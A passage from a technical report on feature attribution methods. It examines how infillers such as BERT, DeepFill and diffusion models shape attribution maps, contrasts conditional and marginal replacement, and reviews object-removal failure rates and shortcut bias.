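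How much harm deletion does also depends on the model. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) ranked attribution methods by how much of a text had to be replaced, in the order each method gave, before the predicted label flipped. It repeated the ranking with three generative editors and four simpler replacements, including deletion and mask tokens. For a classifier fine-tuned on film reviews, all seven produced similar rankings. For a general-purpose model trained to follow instructions, only the generative editors produced rankings similar to one another. Pham and colleagues tested fine-tuned BERT classifiers, so their finding may not carry over to general-purpose language models.

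### The reply that a predictable word is redundant

Harbecke and Alt interpret an attribution as the value of the information that a word adds for the model. In his thesis, *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke (2021) argues that a word adds negligible information if the context already makes it very probable. On this view, the low attribution for "stepping" is correct, because a reader can infer the word from "a good ___ stone".

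As with the two thermometers, this answer is reasonable if the map is meant to show what information would be lost, but Pham and colleagues want to know which words the classifier uses.

The reply is also weaker when words predict each other. BERT gives "stone" a probability of 0.9760 when "stepping" is visible, and gives "stepping" a slightly higher one when "stone" is visible. Each word is redundant given the other, so neither can get an attribution of more than about 0.02 in probability. The pair may still carry information that the rest of the sentence lacks.

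Harbecke uses the example review "good film, but very glum", which his classifier scored at 0.98 for "positive". He sampled 100 replacements for each word and punctuation mark from BERT. BERT returned the original full stop all 100 times, so its attribution would be zero for any classifier. It returned "good" 34 times, and some of the alternatives, such as "lovely", also kept the score high. Deleting "good" gave it an attribution of 0.98, while the replacements Harbecke lists imply an attribution of at most 0.43.

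"Glum" is a negative word, but it got a positive attribution because BERT most often replaced it with "bad", which lowered the score to 0.003. The attribution reflects that "glum" lowers the score less than "bad" does, but a reader who sees the highlight could easily conclude that the classifier treats "glum" as praise. Harbecke accepts that replacing one word at a time cannot capture the structure of "good", "but" and "glum", where two of the words may already determine the sentiment of the third.

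His tests on grammar show a different problem. The classifier had to decide whether a sentence was grammatical, but BERT mostly suggests words that make a sentence grammatical. In sentences that the classifier correctly called unacceptable, the highest attribution averaged 0.893. In acceptable sentences it averaged 0.172, since the replacements seldom broke the grammar. The classifier may well rely on a verb having the right form, but the attributions will not show this if the infiller always supplies a suitable verb.

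Redundancy cannot fully explain this result, because at least part of the difference is infiller error. The dataset contains many ungrammatical sentences, so BERT's suggestions do not follow the true conditional distribution. Harbecke acknowledges this mismatch and also warns that a sentence can be wrong in more ways than it can be right, so grammatical and ungrammatical sentences need not have similar attributions.

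### Leaving out the original word

An obvious remedy is to drop the original word from the average. This removes the factor 1 − q, so the decisive word in the earlier example gets its full 0.90.

Pham and colleagues consider this remedy and reject it. If BERT is nearly certain of the original word, all other words together have a probability close to zero, so the classifier would again be scoring implausible text. BERT ranks "rolling" next after "stepping", with a probability of 0.0050, and then "casting", with 0.0021.

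This objection is hard to reconcile with their finding that deleting a single word does little harm. "A good rolling stone for director Sprecher" is a strange phrase, but hardly stranger than the same phrase with a word missing. The remedy also works better for less predictable words, because the remaining suggestions are then plausible.

An infiller can also replace a word with a near-duplicate that keeps most of its meaning. In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT gives "balloons" a probability of 0.9628 and "balloon" 0.0282. If "balloons" were excluded, "balloon" would have about three quarters of the remaining probability.

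Pham and colleagues suggest that input marginalization may be more useful for whole phrases. Hiding all of "stepping stone" would remove the clue each word gives about the other. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* (2024), which uses attributions to train text models, shows why this may not be enough. When several words are missing and their probabilities are multiplied, the sentence built from BERT's most probable words outweighs all the others, which "often degenerates the calculation of attribution score". The phrase gets almost no credit if that sentence is the original, and otherwise its attribution depends almost entirely on one fill.

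### Substitutes that differ from the original

Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, looked for the same problem in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They ran FIDO's mask search with three kinds of fill. The simplest replaced the removed pixels with the background colour. The second came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They trained the VAE to predict missing pixels from the rest of the digit.

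The third fill came from a knockoff, a synthetic copy of the input designed to be as uncorrelated with the original as possible. Swapping any set of original pixels for their knockoffs must leave the overall distribution of the data unchanged, and the knockoff must carry no information about the label beyond what the original provides. An exact copy would meet both conditions, so the knockoff also needs low correlation with the original to make the fill less likely to restore what the mask removed.

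The difference was clearest under the preservation objective with a classifier that only distinguished 3 from 8. With VAE fills, the maps often marked just a few pixels at the ends or curves of the digit. With knockoff fills, the maps marked whole strokes and the empty areas where a 3 would need more ink to become an 8. The VAE rarely changed background pixels, so marking those empty areas did little to preserve the classifier's output. Popescu and colleagues conclude that generative infillers can hide relevant regions by predicting them too well.

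Knockoffs often failed differently, by resembling a typical digit of the same class. Replacing parts of a 3 with parts of a more typical 3 does not show what distinguishes it from an 8. Same-class knockoffs were more common for 5 and 6, where the knockoff maps were also noisier. Popescu and colleagues used a single generated knockoff per image throughout the search, so a poor one affected the entire map.

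They evaluated all ten digits with the same saliency metric as Chang and colleagues, on which lower scores are better. With the middle of their three cutoffs and the preservation objective, knockoffs averaged −0.391, the VAE −0.334 and the background colour −0.228. Scores varied widely between digits. On 3, knockoffs scored −0.340 and the VAE 0.739, but on 2 the VAE did better, with −0.544 to the knockoffs' −0.296. Knockoffs did consistently well only on 0, 3 and 8, possibly because the knockoff of one of these digits tended to look like another of them.

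It is harder to say whether the VAE maps missed anything the classifier relied on. A person would compare the whole left side of a 3 and an 8, but a network might rely on only the tips of the strokes, in which case the smaller map would be the accurate one. Popescu and colleagues had no independent record of what their classifiers used, and left natural photographs to later work.

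## The case that dependence on the data is intended

Whether "stepping" should get credit in "a good stepping stone" depends on what its attribution should measure. It could measure how much the prediction would change if the information in the word were unavailable. That change would be small, because the word can be inferred from the rest of the phrase. It could instead measure how much the output would change if someone altered only that word, which may be a lot. This report calls these the information question and the intervention question.

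A low attribution for a predictable part is correct if one is asking the information question. The factor 1 − q, which Pham and colleagues object to, is then part of the measurement, and the only fault to look for is infiller error.

### Removal as not knowing

Covert and colleagues give the most formal argument for this view. A classifier's score estimates the probability of a class given the whole input. They propose that its score on a partial input should be the probability of the class given only the kept part. The only calculation consistent with the rules of probability is then the average in the general formula for attributions, with the fills drawn from an assumed distribution of inputs, q. If q is the true distribution of the data, a perfect infiller would give the same average.

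Grey patches fit the same formula, with a q that puts all its probability on grey. This assumes that the removed region does not depend on the rest of the picture. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) finds that several existing methods also define attribution relative to an assumed distribution of the data. On this account, a grey patch is no more neutral than an infiller, and its assumption is less realistic.

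The proof doesn't determine which q to use. Covert and colleagues call the true distribution the natural choice, but that is an additional assumption. Their starting point is also disputable, since someone who only wants to know which inputs a classifier uses doesn't need to treat its score on a partial input as a probability.

This average can also be calculated without an infiller, by training a second network to predict the classifier's output from inputs with parts blanked out. Covert and colleagues prove that, with suitable training objectives, the best such network returns the same average. A predictable word would still get little credit, even though nothing had generated a replacement for it, so the low attribution comes from the choice to measure this average rather than from the infiller.

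### Two inputs that always agree

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a simple example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1) it returns 1, while its average output over the data is ½.

As with the two thermometers, both inputs get an attribution of zero when they are removed one at a time under the information question. Under the intervention question, the replacement for x₁ does not depend on x₂. It is 0 half the time, so the average output falls to ½ and x₁ gets an attribution of ½.

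Removing both inputs lowers the expected output by ½ under either question, so the two zeros miss the pair's contribution. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of removing features one at a time and prefer the Shapley value, which reveals the features one by one in every order and averages the change each one makes. Under the information question, whichever input comes first raises the expected output from ½ to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ¼.

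| Replacement for a missing input | Calculation | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn given the other input (information question) | one at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Drawn given the other input (information question) | Shapley value | ¼ | ¼ |
| Drawn without regard to the other input (intervention question) | either | ½ | 0 |
| Always 0 | one at a time | 1 | 0 |
| Always 1 | one at a time | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows correspond to constant fills, such as a grey patch or a blank token. These fills compare the input with one fixed alternative, so the result depends on that alternative. If the constant happens to match the input, the result doesn't show which features the model uses.

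Input marginalization and the sliding patch with an inpainter work like the top row. A zero from either method does not show whether the classifier ignores a part or the rest of the input makes it redundant. Shapley values would give a redundant part some credit, but they would also credit parts that the classifier ignores.

### Explaining a model by changing its inputs

For Janzing and colleagues, the ¼ for x₂ is a mistake, because the model does not use x₂. They trace the mistake to a confusion between a feature of the world and the number that someone enters into a program. People's heights and weights are related, but anyone can type in a different weight and leave the height as it was. The entries cause the program's output, so explaining the program means asking what happens when an entry changes. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that someone sets instead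 of merely observing, the expected output with the entries T set is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\, f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}}) \,\right]$$

The remaining entries keep their usual joint distribution and are not adjusted to match the entries that were set. This calculation requires no knowledge of what causes what in the real world.

SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, is based in theory on conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so the software approximated them with marginal ones. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages were the right quantity to compute, and they warn against attempts to "improve" the approximation. The same reasoning applies to infillers. In the example, x₁ gets its full ½ from a crude infiller that ignores x₂ but zero from a perfect one, so a better infiller can make the attribution worse for someone asking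 the intervention question.

Their experiments add little to this argument. They repeatedly trained linear models on smartphone motion data and compared each attribution with a reference value, the feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Marginal replacement came closer to this value than conditional replacement did. But for a linear model, marginal Shapley values compute that same reference value, so the test assumes the answer it is meant to support.

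The main objection to intervening is again that it extrapolates to inputs that never occur, such as (0, 1) in the example. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) adds that someone who controls the model can change its behaviour on such inputs to manipulate the explanation. Extrapolation is especially bad for images, where a random draw means pasting in the same region from another picture. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, show that treating a handwritten digit this way produces jumbles of strokes from different digits.

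### Models that differ only on inputs that never occur

Frye and colleagues also question whether it matters which input a model reads. In the two-input example, a model that returns x₁, one that returns x₂, and one that returns their average all give the same output on every input that occurs. Both inputs get a conditional Shapley value of ¼ in all three models. The marginal values are ½ and 0 for the first model, 0 and ½ for the second, and ¼ and ¼ for the third. Frye and colleagues consider such differences misleading because they reflect how the model is written rather than how it behaves on the data.

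They tested this on census records by training a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then training it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original on 98.5% of the data. Its overall attribution for sex was zero with marginal replacement, but the two networks had similar attributions with conditional replacement. An auditor who relied on the marginal figure could conclude that the bias was gone, although almost all the decisions were the same.

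The zero attribution still shows that changing only the entry for sex has little effect on the altered network's output. The conditional figure is also incomplete, because it can't show whether the network reconstructs a person's sex from other columns or uses columns that are only correlated with it.

Another of their experiments shows how badly unrealistic inputs can distort attributions. They generated data with 20 features that normally agree, apart from random noise, and outliers in which the first five features disagree with the rest. Their detectors classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features received the five largest attributions. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because mixing values from different points produced new outliers, which the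 detector flagged. Conditional replacement had a far lower error rate. The test favours the information question because correctness was defined by how the data were generated, but the artificial outliers are a problem for anyone who wants to intervene.

As a classifier approaches perfect accuracy, its conditional average approaches the true probability of the class given the kept part. Frye and colleagues tested this connection on a model that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs and measured how much accuracy each drug added on average. The results agreed with the original model's conditional attributions, which is good evidence that such attributions measure how informative a feature is. Their limit is that all perfect classifiers would get the same attributions, even if they used different features.

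### Which question suits which use

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the application. One of their examples is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change after a rejection. They trained a model to predict defaults on real loans, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with the average value, starting with the highest attribution. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal attributions. The test favours the marginal method because it changes some features without adjusting the others, but the applicant is asking about changes of that kind.

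Their other example is a biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones because they spread credit across each group. However, marginal attributions did about as well when the model spread its weight over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Even when the aim is to learn about the data, changing the model may therefore work better than changing the attribution method.

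Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best in most uses of explainable AI, where the purpose is to explain the model itself. Recent work also distinguishes the questions. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses marginal replacement by default and examines conditional replacement separately, because that "changes the question being answered". *Null importance* (2026) defines the effects of intervening on a feature separately from statistical association and usefulness for prediction.

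Debugging usually requires answering the intervention question. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a ship classifier will fail on ships in dry dock. An infiller that replaces the water with more water doesn't help, because the developer needs to know how the classifier handles the ship without water. The same applies to the two-input model if its inputs are sensors and one may break. The model that reads only x₁ will fail when the first sensor does, and conditional attributions don't show this.

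The information question suits a researcher who wants to know which parts of an image carry evidence that the other parts lack. It can also help an auditor look for proxies for a protected characteristic. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and conditional attributions still assigned importance to the index because it was correlated with features the model used. Someone who took the attributions as a list of the features the model uses would wrongly conclude that body mass index was one of them. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

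### What authors need to report

The same heatmap could answer either question, so its author has to say which one it answers. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, including three items directly relevant here. Authors should state the reference values or distribution used for comparison, what it means for a feature to be absent, and which known failures are likely in their setting. The two questions are easy to confuse. The survey itself describes the method of Frye and colleagues as computing the interventional quantity, although that method's formula conditions on the remaining features.

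When an inpainter fills the gaps, readers need to know what data it was trained on and how much of the input it receives. Covert and colleagues mention one method, Prediction Difference Analysis, that conditions only on the pixels bordering the gap, so its fills can miss clues elsewhere in the picture. Readers also need to know how many fills were used per gap and whether they were random draws or a single best guess. Because of the zeros in the two-input example, authors should also say whether they removed parts one at a time or in combination.

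An author who asks the information question also needs to show that the infiller comes close to the true conditional distribution. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists the difficulty of estimating conditional averages as a disadvantage of this approach. This evidence matters because, in Harbecke's grammar tests, BERT's preference for grammatical sentences made its fills unrepresentative of the dataset. An author who asks the intervention question instead needs to explain why the classifier's output on the altered inputs is meaningful.

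*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, for example, warns that its results may partly reflect the inpainter's learned priors, and that the inpainter may have changed parts of the scene outside the mask.

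## What infillers put into the gap: restored objects, invented objects and dataset bias

How much such warnings matter depends on how often real infillers go wrong, which depends on what a fill should contain. Suppose a mask hides half of a parked car and the infiller completes the car. The completed car is a mistake under Agarwal and Nguyen's causal ideal, which is the same scene with the object removed, but not under the information question, because the visible half of a car implies the other half. Most published failure rates come from photo-editing research and count failed removals, so they can overstate infiller error for someone asking the information question.

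### Restored objects

Agarwal and Nguyen give a clear example of restoration with the freight-car photograph whose background they greyed out. When they instead covered part of the car with a grey square, the "freight car" score fell from 0.832 to 0.391, an attribution of 0.441 for that part. DeepFill fills the same square by continuing the car across it, and the score falls less. If the completed car scored 0.80, for example, the attribution would be only 0.032.

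Agarwal and Nguyen present the smaller drop as an improvement, since most of the car is still in the picture. Some of the 0.441 drop probably comes from the strange grey square. But the score for the completed car can't show whether the classifier needed the covered part, because the infiller supplied a substitute.

The problem gets worse when a small patch slides over a large object, such as a car. At each position the inpainter rebuilds the missing piece from the rest of the car, so every piece can get a low attribution even though the score falls substantially when a larger mask removes the whole car. Each piece is redundant given the others, as with the two thermometers.

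Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53-by-53-pixel patch across a photograph of a nail. When the patch was filled with grey, the score started to fall while the patch was still far from the nail and approached zero once the patch covered most of it. When DeepFill filled the patch, the score stayed fairly steady until the patch covered a large part of the nail, at which point one sample scored 0.394. The size of the patch matters, because a smaller one would have left more of the nail visible and made it easier for DeepFill to restore.

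In *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, the supplement to their paper, Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that inpainters which also receive the image's class could improve their methods further. Such an inpainter would probably paint more convincing freight cars, but it would also restore them more often. They also describe photographs in which the inpainted sliding patch located the object less accurately than the grey one did. In these cases, the maps picked out a few unique features of the object. This may be because DeepFill can continue a repeated pattern, such as the panels of a freight car, but can't guess a feature that appears only once. The map would then favour features that are hard to predict.

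### Invented content in large gaps

Agarwal and Nguyen compared deletion with preservation on 50 random ImageNet photographs of birds, using a segmentation model to outline each bird. DeepFill painted a plausible background over the gap when they removed the bird, but when they removed everything except the bird, it painted scenery containing feathers and beaks that looked pasted from the bird.

The difference arises because DeepFill was trained to fill gaps in otherwise intact scenes. Its attention layer uses features from the visible part of the image, so it can replace a missing bird with grass and sky. When everything except the bird is missing, only plumage is available, and DeepFill's training never required it to generate a landscape around a cut-out animal.

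If an infiller adds feathers to the scenery, a preservation search may stop too early, just as it would if the infiller completed a bird from its beak. Agarwal and Nguyen judged the fills by eye and did not measure their effect on an attribution map, so their test doesn't show how often this happens.

*Dreaming of Electrical Waves* (2023) also tested large gaps, using simulated waves of electrical activity in heart tissue. A diffusion model filled a square in the middle of each picture that covered 5% to 80% of the area. Across 500 repeats of the same task, simple waves came out much the same whatever the size of the gap. In other cases, a large gap led to many different spiral patterns, including some whose topology had changed.

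The study calls this variation hallucination and attributes it to the model's freedom to choose among many solutions. But some of the variation may be legitimate. If several waves fit the visible border equally well, a perfect infiller would produce all of them over repeated draws. An infiller is wrong if it produces waves that can't occur, or produces the possible ones in the wrong proportions. A simulation could help check for these errors, because a researcher can generate as many real waves as the comparison needs.

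Invented tissue in patients' scans is harder to measure. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) compared ten diffusion models by hiding part of each image, filling it in and scoring the fill against the original. The study gave every model the same masks, and it copied the original pixels back outside the gap so that changes to the surroundings could not affect the scores. These scores do not give a hallucination rate, which would require someone to judge whether the rest of the scan supports each structure in the fill. A fill could match the original well on average and still contain a small false lesion, and a classifier trained to find lesions might respond strongly to it.

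### When diffusion models fail to remove an object

Filling small gaps in intact scenes avoids the feathers, but diffusion models often draw an object where a user wants background. *ReMOVE* (2024), which proposes a score for object removal, shows Stable Diffusion replacing the unwanted object with another that varies with the random seed. A test that only checks whether the original object is gone would accept all of these fills. Agarwal and Nguyen's recognition test has the same weakness, because it would have counted a fill showing a different species of bird as a successful removal.

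In *RORem*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often object removal succeeds. They masked an object in each of 500 photographs and asked five volunteers to judge the models' results. The models included their own, also called RORem, as well as SDXL, a larger successor to the original Stable Diffusion, and LaMa, which is not a diffusion model. The researchers also tested CLIPAway, PowerPaint and DesignEdit, which are diffusion-based methods for removing or editing objects.

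| Model | Successful removals, 512-pixel images | Successful removals, 1,024-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL inpainting | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| CLIPAway | 32.4% | 23.8% |
| DesignEdit | 29.2% | 52.4% |
| LaMa | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| PowerPaint | 55.8% | 46.8% |
| RORem | 76.2% | 70.2% |

SDXL had a failure rate of about 80%, even though it received a written description of the background. The volunteers also considered the quality of the result, so this rate may include blurred or partly removed objects as well as inserted ones. In the examples that Li and colleagues show, SDXL often left some or all of the object in place, LaMa mostly produced blur, and PowerPaint sometimes drew something else, including nonexistent words on a sign. In an attribution map, a restored sign would lower the sign's attribution, while an invented object might raise or lower it.

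Li and colleagues blame the usual way of training inpainters. A program hides random parts of photographs and rewards the model for reproducing the original pixels, so if the mask covers a cat, the model is rewarded for redrawing the cat.

To change this, they retrained SDXL on pairs of pictures with and without an object. Some pairs came from videos in which an object moved through a scene filmed by a fixed camera. Human annotators later picked out successful removals by the model, and Li and colleagues added these to the training data. The success rate rose from 7.6% before retraining to 38.6% after the first stage and 76.2% at the end. (The starting figure is lower than SDXL's score in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

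Image-quality scores tracked this improvement poorly. Between the first stage and the last round of automatic selection, the success rate almost doubled, from 38.6% to 75.4%, while PSNR, a standard measure of pixel accuracy, rose only from 28.41 to 28.78. A final round on sharper photographs then raised PSNR to 31.10 but increased the success rate by less than one percentage point. Readers can therefore learn little about restoration from an infiller's image-quality scores alone.

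### Do better generators insert fewer objects?

In *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted unwanted objects separately from other faults, defining them as objects that neither the visible part of the picture nor the user's instructions support. Their test set has 2,000 images of landscapes, interiors, buildings and everyday scenes, with masks covering 20% to 80% of the picture. A vision-language model and human judges both assessed the fills.

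| Inpainter | Unwanted objects, judged by the model | Unwanted objects, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the prompt "background" | 675 | 274 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Wang and colleagues' correction | 136 | 87 |
| FLUX-Fill | 72 | 27 |
| FLUX-Fill with their improved correction | 50 | 5 |

If these counts cover all 2,000 images, people found unwanted objects in about 14% of the fills from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1.4% of those from FLUX-Fill, a newer model. This is good evidence that better generators add fewer unwanted objects. The absolute rates are less certain, because the model-based count was about two and a half times the human count for both uncorrected inpainters. The rates are also not comparable with Li and colleagues' failure rates, because many of Wang and colleagues' masks were irregular and did not cover a particular object, and an object that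 the surroundings clearly implied would not count as unwanted.

Progress has also been uneven among tools built for removal. *CLIPAway* (2024) directs diffusion models towards the background to stop them from redrawing removed objects, but the volunteers in Li and colleagues' test accepted fewer than a third of its results. *OSOR* (2026), which introduces a competing method, also reports that CLIPAway often invents content inside the mask, whereas newer removers such as OmniPaint and OmniEraser do so only occasionally. *OSOR* bases this comparison on selected examples and gives no rate for either group.

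Wang and colleagues identify several reasons why inpainters add objects. One that matters especially for attribution is that the visible part of the picture may contain traces of what is missing, such as a shadow, a reflection or other objects of the same kind. CLIPAway leaves shadows in place unless the mask includes them, and an infiller may then redraw the object to match its shadow.

The shape of the mask can also reveal the missing object. A seal-shaped hole suggests a seal even if the surrounding ice does not. LIME's superpixels follow edges in the image and segmentation masks trace whole objects, so both can give the infiller this clue, unlike a sliding square, whose shape is always the same.

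This leak is a problem even for the information question, where the fill should depend only on the kept pixels. If the infiller also uses the outline of the gap, it recovers information that the method was supposed to remove, which makes the attribution too small. Wang and colleagues suggest changing the mask's shape or enlarging it by five to twenty pixels. But Lindl and colleagues found that even an eight-pixel enlargement gave worse saliency scores than none.

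Newer generators don't clearly reduce visible seams. Stable Diffusion and FLUX work on a compressed version of the image, and compression shifts the colours slightly. When the program pastes the original surroundings back, this shift can leave an edge around the fill. Wang and colleagues measured the mismatch at this edge, with lower scores meaning a better match. On their own test set, FLUX-Fill scored 69.4, Stable Diffusion 63.8 and the older LaMa 46.3. On Places2, a standard set of scene photographs, FLUX-Fill was far better, at 69.3 against 160.7 for Stable Diffusion and 153.7 for LaMa. If the mask follows an object's outline, the seam may also preserve some of the evidence the mask was meant to remove.

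### A good remover can be a poor sampler

A model that always removes the object is a sensible choice for finding out how the classifier would respond to the same scene without it. A model trained to paint only background is less suited to the information question, because there the infiller should draw objects as often as they really occur in such gaps.

The correction that Wang and colleagues use shows how this can happen. They first train a second network to predict the missing pixels with the smallest squared error. Its best strategy is to predict the average of all plausible fills, which looks blurry but rarely contains an object that the surroundings don't strongly imply. They then use this average to guide the generator. In their analysis, the guided generator draws a fill z with probability

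$$p_\lambda(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{-\lambda d(z)^2}$$

Here p(z) is the generator's original probability for the fill, d(z) is the distance between the fill and the blurry average, and λ is the guidance strength. Unusual fills become much rarer, even realistic ones.

In the desk example, suppose the gap really contains a keyboard three times in four and a plate of food one time in four. The correct attribution is then 0.25. If the guidance divides the odds of a plate by 50, plates appear in less than 1% of the fills and the attribution falls to about 0.10. The fills would all still look realistic, but the map would understate how much the hidden object mattered.

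Wang and colleagues accept that their method reduces variety, but they argue that it mainly suppresses objects that the visible scene doesn't justify. Their corrected version of FLUX-Fill produced images closer to the originals than plain FLUX-Fill did, so the correction did not harm realism overall. This result doesn't show whether rare objects still appear at the right rate.

The specialised removers reproduced the original pictures less closely than FLUX-Fill did. On Wang and colleagues' test set, the average perceptual distance from the original was 0.156 for FLUX-Fill, 0.184 for OmniPaint and 0.276 for OmniEraser. Some of this gap probably arises because the removers leave out objects that were in the originals.

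Scores designed for photo editing can make the wrong infiller look best. *OmniPaint* (2025) introduces a score that searches the filled region for object-like structures and penalizes those whose features don't match the paired part of the image. A second term measures how well the fill blends with the background. The score is useful for choosing an object remover, but it doesn't measure how often a real scene would contain an object there.

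### Seals that stay and boats that never appear

The harbour-seal study shows how hard it can be to tell the infiller's failures from the detector's. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues tried to remove the seals from 44 images, but the detector still reported at least one seal in eight of those images.

The study gives a mean confidence of 0.108 for those eight images, which can't be right because the detector only counted detections with a confidence of at least 0.40. The formula in the appendix averages over all 44 images and counts an image without detections as zero. Averaging over only the eight images gives about 0.59, not far below the original average of 0.696, so the detector remained fairly confident when removal failed.

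Stable Diffusion may have redrawn a seal in some of these images, or the detector may have mistaken ice for one. The detector may also have found a seal outside the filled area. The masks covered only seals that it had detected with a confidence of at least 0.40. In some images, removing one seal raised the detector's confidence in a neighbouring seal, which could push an unmasked one over the threshold.

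Replacing seals with boats often failed in a different way. In 24 of the 44 images, Stable Diffusion removed the seal but drew no boat. The appendix lists the removal and replacement prompts together, and none mentions a boat, so it is hard to tell whether the model or a weak prompt caused the failures. An automatic method that assumed every replacement had worked would have described more than half of these images incorrectly.

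The detector still reported seals in half of the 20 images with a plausible boat, either because it confuses boats with seals or because the seal-shaped gaps made the boats look like seals. Running the detector on real drone photographs of boats would help separate these explanations. If it reported seals in those too, the detector would be at least partly at fault.

Detections remained in 18 of the 44 boat edits. Ten of these images contained a plausible boat, which apparently leaves eight where the inpainter drew no boat and the detector still found a seal. That is also the number of failed removals, but the study does not report whether they were the same images.

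When Aghakishiyeva and colleagues placed real seals on generated backgrounds, the detector also reported seals among the clouds and in objects in a photographic studio. Only 42 of 660 such images lost their detections, but an image counts towards the 42 only if the detector finds nothing anywhere in it, so a false detection in the background could hide a missed seal. Beaches, rocks and snow, three of the 15 backgrounds, accounted for about 29 of the 42 failures. The detector may also struggle with these textures in real photographs, but this would need to be tested.

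All the main edits used the same random seed, which makes the study easier to repeat but doesn't show how often another seed would have produced a boat where this one did not. *ReMOVE* found that changing the seed can change which object Stable Diffusion draws, so a single fill for each image is weak evidence about that image.

### When both models learned the same shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but isn't part of what people mean by the class. Suppose a classifier learned from photographs in which 95% of cows stand on grass. It gives a cow a score of 0.95 on grass and 0.35 on sand, so it relies on the grass. Someone masks the grass in a photograph of a cow and uses an infiller to replace it.

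If the infiller learned from the same photographs, it paints grass 95% of the time, and the ground gets an attribution of 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. The shortcut almost disappears from the map. Infillers trained on other photographs give very different results for the same classifier and the same image:

| Photographs used to train the infiller | Fills with grass | Attribution of the ground |
|---|---|---|
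| The classifier's own training data | 95% | 0.03 |
| A mixture of farms and deserts | 60% | 0.24 |
| Mostly beaches | 10% | 0.54 |

Each of these infillers could paint well and still produce these results. The first infiller's result is the correct answer to the information question for the training data, because a cow in those photographs already implies grass. But 0.03 would mislead a farmer who plans to use the classifier in a desert. A better generator trained on the same photographs would not help, since it would learn the link between cows and grass at least as well.

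Agarwal and Nguyen paired each classifier with a DeepFill model trained on the same dataset, so DeepFill could restore any shortcut that both networks had learned. Their benchmark scores can't rule this out, because an attribution map that omits the background may even score better at locating the object.

Training the infiller on different data from the model being explained avoids some shared shortcuts, but it introduces the infiller's own biases. In the seal study, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues trained the detector on drone photographs taken from 60 to 85 metres above the ground, but filled the gaps with a general-purpose version of Stable Diffusion. Boats and drifting ice seen from that height are probably rare in general image collections, which may be one reason the inpainter performed poorly on boats. The researchers did not test this explanation by training an inpainter on drone photographs.

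Experiments on text give more direct evidence that an infiller's training data can change attributions. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the word "film" in one review lost almost all of its attribution, although the classifier stayed the same. Harbecke's grammar tests show the effect of mismatched data, because BERT's replacements were more grammatical than the text in the dataset.

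For images, researchers have measured social bias mostly in complete generated pictures. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work which found that diffusion models can exaggerate imbalances of gender, race and age in their training data. Text-to-image models also tend to show people of a particular gender when the prompt names an occupation.

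The same tendency could distort an attribution if it carries over to infilling. For example, a classifier that recognises nurses might score a picture at 0.90 when the nurse is a woman and 0.60 when the nurse is a man, and 80% of nurses in the real data might be women. If a woman's face were masked and the infiller drew women 80% of the time, the face would get an attribution of 0.06. An infiller that exaggerated the imbalance and drew women 90% of the time would halve this to 0.03, so the classifier would appear less dependent on gender than it is. A man's face would get −0.24 with the accurate infiller and −0.27 with the biased one.

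It is uncertain how much of the bias remains when most of the picture is fixed. Hands, clothes and hair outside the mask may largely determine the apparent gender of the person the generator fills in. Shi and colleagues studied whole images rather than infills, and they did not measure how the bias affected another model's attribution map. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured failed removals and unwanted objects, but they did not compute attributions.

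Shi and colleagues separate the activity inside a diffusion model into many simpler features, find the ones that most affect a social attribute such as gender, and strengthen or weaken them while the model generates an image. If this also works for infilling, a researcher could change only the infiller's bias, keeping the classifier, photograph and mask the same, and measure how much the attributions change.

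## Evaluation scores that share the infiller or reward its knowledge

Restored and invented content would matter less if a test could show when an attribution map no longer describes the classifier. The usual test removes the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and checks how quickly the class score falls. But this test must also fill the gaps, so the fill can affect its result as much as it affects the map.

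### A test that uses the same language model

Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization on SST-2, a version of the film-review dataset with only positive and negative labels. They replaced the highest-ranked words one by one with BERT's most likely prediction and measured the area under the class-score curve, where lower is better.

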